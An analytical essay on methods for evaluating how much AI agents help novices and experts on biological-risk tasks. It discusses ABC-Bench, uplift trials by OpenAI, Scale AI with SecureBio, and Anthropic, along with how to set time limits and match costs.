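If the experts were well chosen, an agent that outscores them can do something that previously required an uncommon skill. A group without that skill would once have had to recruit someone who has it, which takes time and risks exposure. An agent might now do that part of the work.

Whether this makes the agent dangerous depends on the rest of the project. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an untrained group has a 20% chance at each. Its chance of completing the project is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If an agent raises the chance at one step to 90%, the group's overall chance is still only about 0.14%.

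Now suppose the group has a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 2% chance at the fifth. Its overall chance of success is about 1.3%, and an agent that raises the fifth step's chance to 90% raises the overall chance to 59%. The agent's score and its lead over experts could be the same in both cases. An evaluator needs to know which steps people are likely to fail, and a comparison on a single task doesn't show this.

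Liu and colleagues designed ABC-Bench's tasks to correspond to consecutive steps on one possible pathway. They argue that a fuller set of such tasks could help estimate an agent's chance of completing the whole pathway. SecureBio describes the three existing tasks as a narrow slice of the capabilities required and states that the results do not show that AI has definitively made it easier to develop a biological weapon.

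#### Can a novice use the skill?

Even when an agent outscores experts, people using it may not. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods in the same format as the Virology Capabilities Test. The best model that Zhang and colleagues ran on it scored 0.492 alone, compared with 0.325 for experts and 0.253 for AI-assisted novices. On the virology test, the assisted novices scored 0.277 and beat the experts.

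SecureBio partly accepts the objection that only someone with training could ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring beginners to the point where they need expert help. This may well be true, but the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't test it, because their novices received the questions already written and did not have to describe a failed experiment themselves.

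Knowledge tests can also miss limits in a model's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. But SecureBio's own biologists, who worked with a version without safeguards, found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. A virologist can provide that input, while a novice often can't and may not realise that the model needs it.

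#### Skills that a screen leaves out

Much of a biologist's expertise is manual. A cloning specialist can handle small volumes without contaminating them and recognise cells that look unhealthy, but neither skill counts in ABC-Bench's scored tasks. An agent can therefore outscore these experts while doing only the part of their job that can be done on a computer.

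## Comparing novices with and without AI

Researchers run uplift trials, which compare novices with and without AI, to measure how much an agent helps them. An agent that outscores experts may help novices a lot or hardly at all.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, assign some to work with AI and the rest to work without it, give both groups the same tasks, and compare their average scores. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in scores is due to AI.

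Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, but in a small trial the groups may still differ by chance. Suppose 20 people take part and four have worked in a laboratory. If the researchers split the 20 at random into two groups of ten, there is a 58% chance that at least three of the four land in the same group, giving it an advantage unrelated to AI. The researchers could prevent this by placing two of the four in each group and randomising the rest, but only if they asked about laboratory work when recruiting.

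Graders should not know which group an answer came from. Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of AI could affect their scores, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers also have to decide whether each participant works in one condition or both. In a between-person design, each participant works either with AI or without it. In a within-person design, each participant does some tasks with AI and others without it, so researchers can compare the same person's results in both conditions.

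A within-person design, in which each novice works both with and without AI, needs far fewer people than a comparison of separate groups. If novices' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the same novice's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks, then with ten people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (0.2² + 0.1²)/10) = 0.10. If ten people each do one task in each condition, differences in ability cancel out and the standard error is √(2 × 0.1²/10), or about 0.045. The within-person design therefore more than halves the standard error with half as many people, provided that AI helps everyone about equally.

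When the same novices work both with and without AI, one condition can affect the other. A novice who learns cell culture from a model on Monday may do better without it on Tuesday, which shrinks the measured uplift. A novice who has got used to the model may try less hard without it, which inflates the uplift. Each person also needs different questions in the two conditions, and the two sets must be equally hard. For a task that takes a whole day, a between-person design, where each novice works in only one condition, is usually more practical.

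### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

An early study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants and was then the largest of its kind that the company knew of. Half were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone attempted the same five written tasks, and specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

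GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer included, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

With 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a considerable benefit. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points, the true uplift would have to be about 1.6 points to have that chance of being detected, nearly twice what OpenAI measured among experts.

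OpenAI also ran many tests, across several measures, five tasks and two groups of people. Each extra test increases the chance of a false positive, so the company applied a correction that makes every test harder to pass. It notes that a difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The same difference could therefore count as significant or not, depending on which tests the researchers planned.

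OpenAI questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Conventional tests are designed mainly to avoid finding an effect that isn't there, but for a developer looking for early signs of danger, missing a real effect may be worse. A larger study would have been more likely to detect a real effect without raising the risk of a false alarm. OpenAI limited this one to 100 people because of cost and security, and because each repetition would expose more people to sensitive information.

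The experts' measured gain was over three times the students', but the groups differed in more than expertise. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time dealing with refusals. About half of the students used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. The students, whose median age was 25, were also older and better educated than OpenAI had planned. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

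GPT-4 had no web browsing or code tools in this study, and models have improved a lot since, so the result can't be applied to a current agent.

### The study by Scale AI and SecureBio

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten of the novices came from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), most of whom had studied subjects such as English, communications or psychology. The other 47 had a STEM background and could program in Python.

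The two groups did different work. The ten non-STEM participants spent two months answering questions from six sets:

- the Virology Capabilities Test;
- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test;
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test;
- World Class Biology;
- LAB-Bench, which covers research skills such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences;
- Humanity's Last Exam.

The 47 STEM participants worked on the three ABC-Bench tasks and Long-Form Virology, a design task in six parts, but most completed only one task.

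For the questions, the researchers used a within-person design, in which each of the ten participants alternated between working with AI and without it. For the longer tasks, they used a between-person design, randomly assigning each of the 47 participants to a task and a condition. The within-person design makes good use of ten people for comparing the two conditions, but it doesn't make them more representative of novices in general, however many questions they answer.

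Participants in the AI group could use o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and several other models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Offering several models is more realistic than offering one, since a real user can ask a second model to check the first. The control group had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off.

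The table gives mean scores for five of the question sets. The last column shows the best model working alone, except for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where it shows the average model. A dash marks a score that the paper does not state as a number.

| Question set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
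| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 |

After statistical adjustment, AI access raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. Novices with AI outscored those without it on seven of the eight sets, with the widest gap on ABC-Bench's fragment design task. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had at least an hour and a half.

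The exception was Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much the models could help.

AI made novices more accurate and more confident, but their confidence often exceeded their accuracy. When they reported being 100% sure of an answer, novices with AI scored about 0.45 on average and those without it scored about 0.35, so AI improved their sense of when they were right.

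Scale AI wrote in a summary for general readers that nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers from the models' safeguards. The figure comes from participants' written comments, in which 10.4% of those with AI mentioned struggling with refusals. The other 89.6% did not mention any such difficulty, which is weaker evidence than if they had said they had none. Still, the researchers had asked them to describe times when a model was unhelpful, so anyone badly hindered by refusals would probably have said so.

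### Why models alone can beat the people using them

On most of the sets for which both scores were available, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who could use it. A novice could in principle have matched the model by pasting in each question and copying out the answer. To see what must have gone wrong, let *m* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone. Let *k* be the share of those correct answers that the novice ends up submitting, and *c* the share of the model's wrong answers that the novice replaces with correct ones. Then:

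novice with AI = *m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 0.492 (*m*) and the novices with AI scored 0.253. The novices therefore ended up with at most 0.253/0.492, or 51%, of the correct answers that the best model could have given them (*k*). The share was 51% if they never corrected the model's mistakes, and lower if they corrected any.

Part of the loss comes from choosing a model. The researchers could identify the best one after scoring every answer, but the novices had to guess. They sent only a third of their messages to the most popular choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 0.413, almost the same as the average model's 0.411. Comparing them only with the best model penalizes them for not picking it, though they had no good way to know which it was.

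Novices also had trouble judging the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of those with AI tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. Checking is sensible, but someone who doesn't know the relevant biology may reject a correct answer because a website seems to contradict it. The researchers also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though this association doesn't prove that deferring would have helped the others.

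The formula may also explain why people sometimes outscore the model. Suppose a novice submits 80% of the model's correct answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. If the model alone scores 0.2, the novice scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.28. If the model alone scores 0.8, a novice with the same rates scores only 0.67. As models improve, people have fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to discard.

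Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern because even the best model scored low on it, but the evidence is thin. The study used 18 questions from the exam, so the novices' score of 0.278 is five correct answers and the model's 0.211 is just under four. A few participants also recognised questions that were posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early.

#### Can an agent's score forecast uplift?

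Developers have sometimes treated a model's score as a forecast of what a novice could do with it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons, it used the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". Anthropic set the threshold at matching or exceeding experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17. Using a stand-in costs little and avoids showing sensitive material to more people, but it assumes that novices would submit whatever the model produced.

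In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI reached 51% of the best model's score on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 70% on LAB-Bench and 132% on Humanity's Last Exam. Because this ratio varies so much between tests, evaluators can't apply a standard discount to a model's score to predict how novices with AI will score.

The gap can be even larger when the model works as an agent. On ABC-Bench's synthesis screening task, novices scored zero both with and without AI, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.39 when Liu and colleagues ran it as an agent. The comparison is imperfect because the novices worked through a chat window and mostly used other models. Still, someone who had seen only the agent's score would have wrongly predicted that AI would raise the novices' scores.

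Forecasting uplift also requires a score for novices working without AI. On Long-Form Virology, novices with AI did reasonably well, but the control group did about as well, so the uplift was about zero. An agent's score is most useful for deciding which tasks to test in a human trial, and a high score on a task that untrained people fail is a good reason to run one.

### Anthropic's trials

Few developers have published trials with human participants. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic says it compares people using its models with people using the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

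The table summarises trials from the system cards of four models. System cards are the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the virology trials, participants wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol fail. The pass mark is the result that Anthropic would have treated as a sign of concern.

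| Model and trial | People with AI / without | Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, planning | 8–10 per group | 63% against 25% (2.53×) | 5×, with 2.8× or less acceptable |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology | 10 / 11 | 1.97×; 5.8 failures | Over 2×, or under 4.5 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, virology | 10 / 6 | 6.6 failures | Under 1.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 in total | About 2× | A significant difference, with some full successes |
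| Claude Mythos Preview, virology | 12 / 6 | 4.3 failures | Under 1.8 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, scenarios | 10 / none described | No plan passed | One plan both credible and substantially improved by the model |

#### The planning trial

In the trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. A group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70×. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

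Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5×, or a raw uplift of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was within the acceptable range, but the company judged it too close to rule out that risk and released the model with stronger safeguards.

This decision was reasonable given the size of the trial. Anthropic reports both averages with a spread of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that figure is the standard deviation among participants, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes values well above 2.8. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the range is wider.

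No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper mark of 5× or 0.8 in this trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the AI group would have given an uplift of only 4×, or a difference of 0.75. An evaluator who sets a pass mark as a ratio should first estimate the control group's score and check that the mark is achievable.

#### Trials with PhD biologists

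Anthropic's later trials tested people with doctorates, so they measure uplift for trained biologists, not novices. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. Anthropic has yet to settle whether a model can replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers, and a trial with novices wouldn't answer that question.

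To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Those using the model averaged 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's score and just under the pass mark of 2 times. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4 averaged 0.498, or 1.82 times the control group's score.

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group did better with the extra days. Anthropic therefore compared each AI group with its own control group. Dividing 0.498 by 1.82 puts the earlier control group at about 0.27. If Anthropic had reused that group, Opus 4.5 would have appeared to give an uplift of about 2.4×, which is above the threshold.

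In the next system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 group's average as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97× to about 1.8×. Small changes in scoring matter here because the result is so close to the pass mark.

In that card, Anthropic also lowered its threshold for an important signal from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8. It said the stricter threshold better represents the obstacles people would face when carrying out a complex protocol. The change did not affect the conclusion about Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures.

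The change did matter for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that people using this model averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old mark but falls well short of the new one. Anthropic set the new mark before this trial, so it wasn't reacting to the result. Its reason for the change is also plausible, since a protocol with four critical failures doesn't work. But a mark that requires nearly complete success can't give much warning before a model becomes dangerous, so evaluators could report results against both marks.

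The creative biology trial tested whether Claude could raise people with strong training to the level of world-class experts. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. One group used the model and the other used only the internet. The AI group scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the model did not reach the pass mark. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but with so few people the trial could have detected only a large difference.

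Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with help from its model Mythos Preview. The company describes no control group, and graders used their own judgment to estimate how much the model had contributed. This kind of exercise can show whether anyone produces an alarming plan, but it can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have written without the model.

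#### An agent alongside the people using it

In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran the model alone as an agent five times, which allows a comparison with the biologists who used it. The agent averaged 4.0 critical failures per protocol, and the biologists averaged 4.3. The agent's protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols. The best protocol from a biologist had two critical failures, and the agent's best had three.

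On average, the biologists neither added much to the model nor lost much by using it, so the agent's score would have predicted assisted people's results well. However, the participants had doctorates and could recognise many of the mistakes and good suggestions that a novice would miss. Running the agent alongside a novice trial would show whether its score also predicts assisted novices' results, and five extra runs cost little compared with recruiting people.

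### What each study means by "novice"

The studies differ a great deal in whom they count as a novice, and some use another word for much the same people.

| Study | Label | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 study | Student | People with at least one university course in biology |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novice | People who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
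| Gupta and colleagues | Non-expert | For biology, people who had passed at least one relevant college course |
| Anthropic, planning trial for Opus 4 | Novice | No criteria given |
| Anthropic, weapons knowledge questions | Novice | People with a STEM degree |

The studies label participants differently. Someone with a bachelor's degree in biology who has done only simple practical classes could count as a student in OpenAI's study, a non-expert for Gupta and colleagues and a novice for Zhang and colleagues. In Anthropic's knowledge test they would be an "intermediate", meaning someone with a degree in the relevant field. Hong and colleagues recruited partly from biological fields, so they might also have counted this person as a novice.

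Descriptions of expert participants also vary. Anthropic called the participants in its Opus 4.5 virology trial PhD-level experts. It described those in the Mythos Preview trial as PhD-level biologists without expertise in biological weapons or defence. The second description is more informative because it identifies expertise that the participants lacked and might need from a model.

The choice of novice can change how large the uplift looks. In an invented example, film graduates score 0.05 without AI and 0.30 with it, while biology graduates score 0.30 without AI and 0.60 with it. The film graduates' score rises sixfold and the biology graduates' score doubles, but the biology graduates gain more points (0.30 against 0.25). If the score is a success rate, biology graduates with AI are also twice as likely to succeed as film graduates with AI. An evaluator worried about how many people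 could complete a task should look at the final scores as well as the ratio.

None of these definitions covers experience with AI, which can vary as much as experience with biology. Some of the novices tested by Zhang and colleagues had evaluated language models or written prompts for them before, so their scores may be higher than those of novices who rarely use a chatbot. OpenAI trained its participants to use the model and found no effect of earlier experience on accuracy, but its groups were too small to settle the question.

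A trial should therefore report each participant's field and level of study, laboratory experience, programming ability and previous use of AI. These details also help show whether the results apply to a safety threshold. For instance, the people described in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 resemble the 47 STEM participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues more than the ten from other fields. But those 47 did only the coding and design tasks, while the ten answered the virology questions. Researchers would have to give the virology questions to science graduates as well to measure uplift on them for the people the thresholds describe.

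## Setting the time limit and matching cost

After choosing the people, an evaluator decides how long they and the agent may work. A time-matched comparison gives both sides the same time allowance, which can mean three things.

| What is equal | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Both may take up to five hours, and either may stop early | How good is each side's final work within a fixed allowance? |
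| Elapsed time | The evaluator compares what both have produced by tomorrow morning | Who is ahead at a deadline? |
| Working hours | The evaluator counts only the hours each spends on the task | Who achieves more per hour of work? |

Suppose a person and an agent both start a job at 9 a.m. on Monday, and each needs 16 hours to do it. The person works eight hours a day and finishes at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The agent works through the night and finishes at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Both work the same number of hours, but the agent takes half the elapsed time. Splitting the job among several copies of the agent might shorten the elapsed time further without reducing the total working hours.

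A time limit that is tight for a person can be ample for an agent. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. They look fewer things up and often write code in one go. People also need time to get started. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

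ABC-Bench's five-hour limit probably constrained the experts much more than the agents. Liu and colleagues report 175 hours of expert work, or about 4.9 hours per submission if that total covers the 34 scored submissions and the two incomplete ones. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents took an average of 11 to 18 minutes on CompBioBench, a set of 100 self-contained problems in computational biology. The tasks differ, but an agent is unlikely to need five hours to design a few DNA fragments.

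Extra time may not help an agent much either, since a long run is often one in which something has gone wrong. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological images, runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10.

Large datasets are an exception. Koch and colleagues gave agents an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data per task, and the agents took 6.8 hours on average and up to 24. A short limit can cut off an agent while its software is still running. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) stopped agents after 30 minutes on each step of a long analysis and graded whatever answer file existed by then. Evaluators should therefore report how many human and agent attempts reached the limit. They should also report any cap on an agent's steps or tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), since such a cap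 can end a run before the time limit.

### Experts with half an hour, novices with ninety minutes

The clearest published mismatch in time is in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes per question on the Virology, Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, three to six times as long.

Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, told general readers that non-experts with AI had outscored trained experts on several benchmarks. More exactly, non-experts with AI and up to 90 minutes outscored experts with no AI and at most 30 minutes. The higher scores could come from the AI, the extra time or both.

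The extra time would have to raise the experts' average by about a quarter on the virology test (from 0.222 to 0.277) and by a third on the Human Pathogen test (from 0.310 to 0.413) to match the novices who used AI. It is hard to say whether it would. Novices without AI also had 90 minutes and scored only 0.051 on the virology test, so time alone did not bring them up to the experts' score. But experts know which papers to look for and may use an extra hour far better than novices.

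The mismatched time limits weaken only some of the study's results. On the Molecular Biology test, the experts beat the AI-assisted novices despite having less time, so matching the limits would probably widen their lead. The uplift figures are also unaffected, because novices with and without AI had the same limits.

Some of the data needed to settle the question may already exist. Zhang and colleagues asked novices for their best guess every 30 minutes, so the assisted novices' scores at the first checkpoint could be compared with the experts' final scores on the same questions. The comparison would still be slightly unfair to the novices, because an expert with a 30-minute limit plans to finish in that time, while a novice at a checkpoint may be halfway through reading a paper.

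A better test would give experts the full 90 minutes and record their answers at 15, 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The researchers should also report how long people actually worked, because novices in the study could stop early if they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

### The gap depends on when the clock stops

The checkpoints also show how uplift changes with time. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of novices without AI stayed largely flat. Novices with AI improved on most sets of tasks, including World Class Biology, the Human Pathogen test and ABC-Bench's fragment design task, but their scores fell slightly on Long-Form Virology.

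When one group improves and the other doesn't, a longer limit produces a larger uplift. The scores below are invented.

| Clock stops at | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60 minutes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 90 minutes | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

An evaluator who stopped the trial at 30 minutes would report less than half of the uplift seen at 90 minutes. If experts averaged 0.28, the assisted novices would score below them at 30 minutes and above them at 60. The later figures are usually more relevant to a safety decision, because someone planning a real project is unlikely to give up after half an hour. If the assisted group's scores are still rising when time runs out, the trial has probably underestimated the uplift.

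When researchers draw such curves, they have to carry forward the answers of people who finish early. For example, suppose ten people attempt a question. After 30 minutes, four have the right answer and leave, and by 60 minutes one of the other six has it too. If the researchers carry forward the early answers, the average correctly rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If they average only the six who kept working, it falls from 0.4 to 0.17, although nobody has got worse.

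#### RE-Bench: a change of leader

Changing the time limit can also reverse a comparison between agents and experts. The best-known case is METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks on which the best agents outscored human experts under short time budgets but scored below them under long ones.

In results from the following year, agents usually fell short of the longer standard. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent reached the average score of people who had worked on the same RE-Bench task for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 40% of its runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. The human experts were allowed AI tools, so their scores do not measure how well people do alone.

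The reversal probably occurs because agents start quickly and then stall, while people start slowly and keep improving. Kwa and colleagues found that most models stopped gaining from larger token budgets well before the maximum. Koch and colleagues note that on PaperBench, where agents had up to 36 hours to replicate machine-learning papers, the agents' performance mostly levelled off after the first hour.

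These agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and experts might not overtake a current agent by the eighth hour. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates were unreliable for tasks that take people more than 16 hours, because its set of tasks could no longer measure performance well at that length. Evaluators still need at least two or three time limits to know whether the curves cross, because a single limit gives only one point on each curve.

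### Whose hours count?

Even experts differ in how much they get done in an hour. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects, who knew the code well. Both groups tried to fix the same real problems.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16× |
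| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | About 5.5× |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14× |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | About 18× |

The contractors were skilled programmers, but they had to learn how the project worked. On issue 8, the contractor took more than five times as long, and the fix still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. Four problems are too few to establish a general ratio, but they do show that familiarity with a project can matter more than years of experience.

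The participants in ABC-Bench were like the contractors, since each task was new to them. A biologist who designs fragments for the same laboratory every week is more like a maintainer. If the software ratios applied to biology, which nobody has shown, work that takes a newcomer five hours would take that biologist between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent that outperforms a newcomer given five hours may be a good substitute for a consultant hired for a single job, but not necessarily for the laboratory's own specialist.

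#### Measuring tasks in human time

Instead of giving people and agents the same limit, METR times people and uses the result to measure how hard a task is. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It is not how long the agent itself works. The formula that Kwa and colleagues fit can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

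Here *t* is how long people take, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the researchers' finding that their models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

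METR bases *t* largely on people who knew little about the project beforehand. In the study of contractors and maintainers, the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Agents never fully solved issue 11 in about 30 attempts, though it took a maintainer five minutes.

A time horizon for biology would require new measurements, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. Kwa and colleagues expect computational biology to differ too.

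The main obstacle is the lack of data on how long tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, identifies only a small set of benchmarks that report these times directly. In biology, the developers of GeneBench-Pro, a set of genomics problems, estimate that each problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four software problems that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes each.

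METR also times only successful attempts. On ABC-Bench, where the experts averaged between 0.20 and 0.33, an evaluator would have few successes to time, and those would come from the fastest and most skilled people. The tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

### What an expert's fee buys

A cost-matched comparison sets equal spending on human pay and on running the agent. The number of agent runs that one person's pay would buy is:

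*n* = *H* / (*c* + *v*)

*H* is the person's pay for the task, *c* is the price of one agent run, and *v* is the cost of checking that run's answer. If a program checks the answers, *v* is close to zero.

In ABC-Bench, *H* is the experts' $200 fee, which did not depend on how long they took. Liu and colleagues don't give a price for their agent runs, so the table uses prices from other work and one assumption. It rounds down to whole runs and treats checking as free.

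| Price per run | Where the price comes from | Runs for $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | Cheapest model tested by Koch and colleagues | 571 |
| $2 | Assumed price for a short task | 100 |
| $20 | One-tenth of the expert's fee | 10 |
| $43 | Average for Koch and colleagues | 4 |
| $129.14 | Most expensive model tested by Koch and colleagues | 1 |

The $43 average is probably too high for ABC-Bench because it comes from tasks as large as a whole research study. The $20 price is a rough estimate based on software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. At the assumed $2 per attempt, the expert's $200 fee would pay for 100 attempts.

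ABC-Bench's published scores do not compare agents and experts at equal cost. Each agent's score is an average over its runs, so it estimates what a single run achieves. At $2 per run, the scores compare $2 of agent work with $200 of expert work.

The result also depends on the hourly rate used for human work. An expert who used the full five hours earned $40 an hour, or $200 in total. Zhang and colleagues paid their coding participants $50 an hour, so a novice who spent five hours on the same kind of task would have cost $250, more than the expert. Kwa and colleagues assumed $143.61 an hour, based on the salary of a Google engineer. At that rate, five hours would cost $718, enough for 16 runs at $43 each, compared with four at the expert's rate.

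Running costs also exclude the cost of preparing the agent. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on each of the two models it tuned most carefully. This adds little to the cost of each run when there are thousands of runs, but a person who needs only one answer would have to pay for all of it or use a less well-tuned agent.

A higher price does not guarantee a better agent. Shaked and Nagisetty found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 12 times as much as MiniMax-M3 and scored only 0.01 higher. An evaluator matching on cost should therefore look for the agent that does best within the budget.

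### Repeated runs are valuable only if someone can check them

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of producing a correct answer in each run. If the runs are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, their chance of ending up with one is 59% with four runs and 89% with ten, by the same calculation as for a panel of experts. A user who can't recognise a correct answer has to pick at random, so their chance stays at 20% however many runs they buy.

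These figures are too optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. METR gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of about 50%. If attempts were independent, ten runs with checkable results would almost guarantee success. In practice, repeated runs could raise the success rate only to about two-thirds.

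Shaked and Nagisetty found something similar in biology. Agents' mean scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13 when they got feedback on wrong answers and up to three attempts in the same session. Across agents, 15% to 24% of the steps passed on the first attempt, and 22% to 34% passed within three. If the three attempts had been independent, 39% to 56% would have passed, even without feedback.

The researchers left multiple-choice steps out of this analysis because agents tended to guess their way through the options. Real users rarely have an answer key that would make such guessing useful.

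For many biology tasks, checking is only partly automatic. A simulator can show that a robot script runs and moves the intended volumes, but not that the DNA will join. Software has the same problem. METR (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes, and they would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests.

An imperfect check limits what extra runs can achieve. If 10% of an agent's answers are correct, and the check passes all of those plus 10% of the wrong ones, only 53% of the answers that pass are correct. More runs make it more likely that at least one answer will pass, but they don't change the share of passing answers that are correct.

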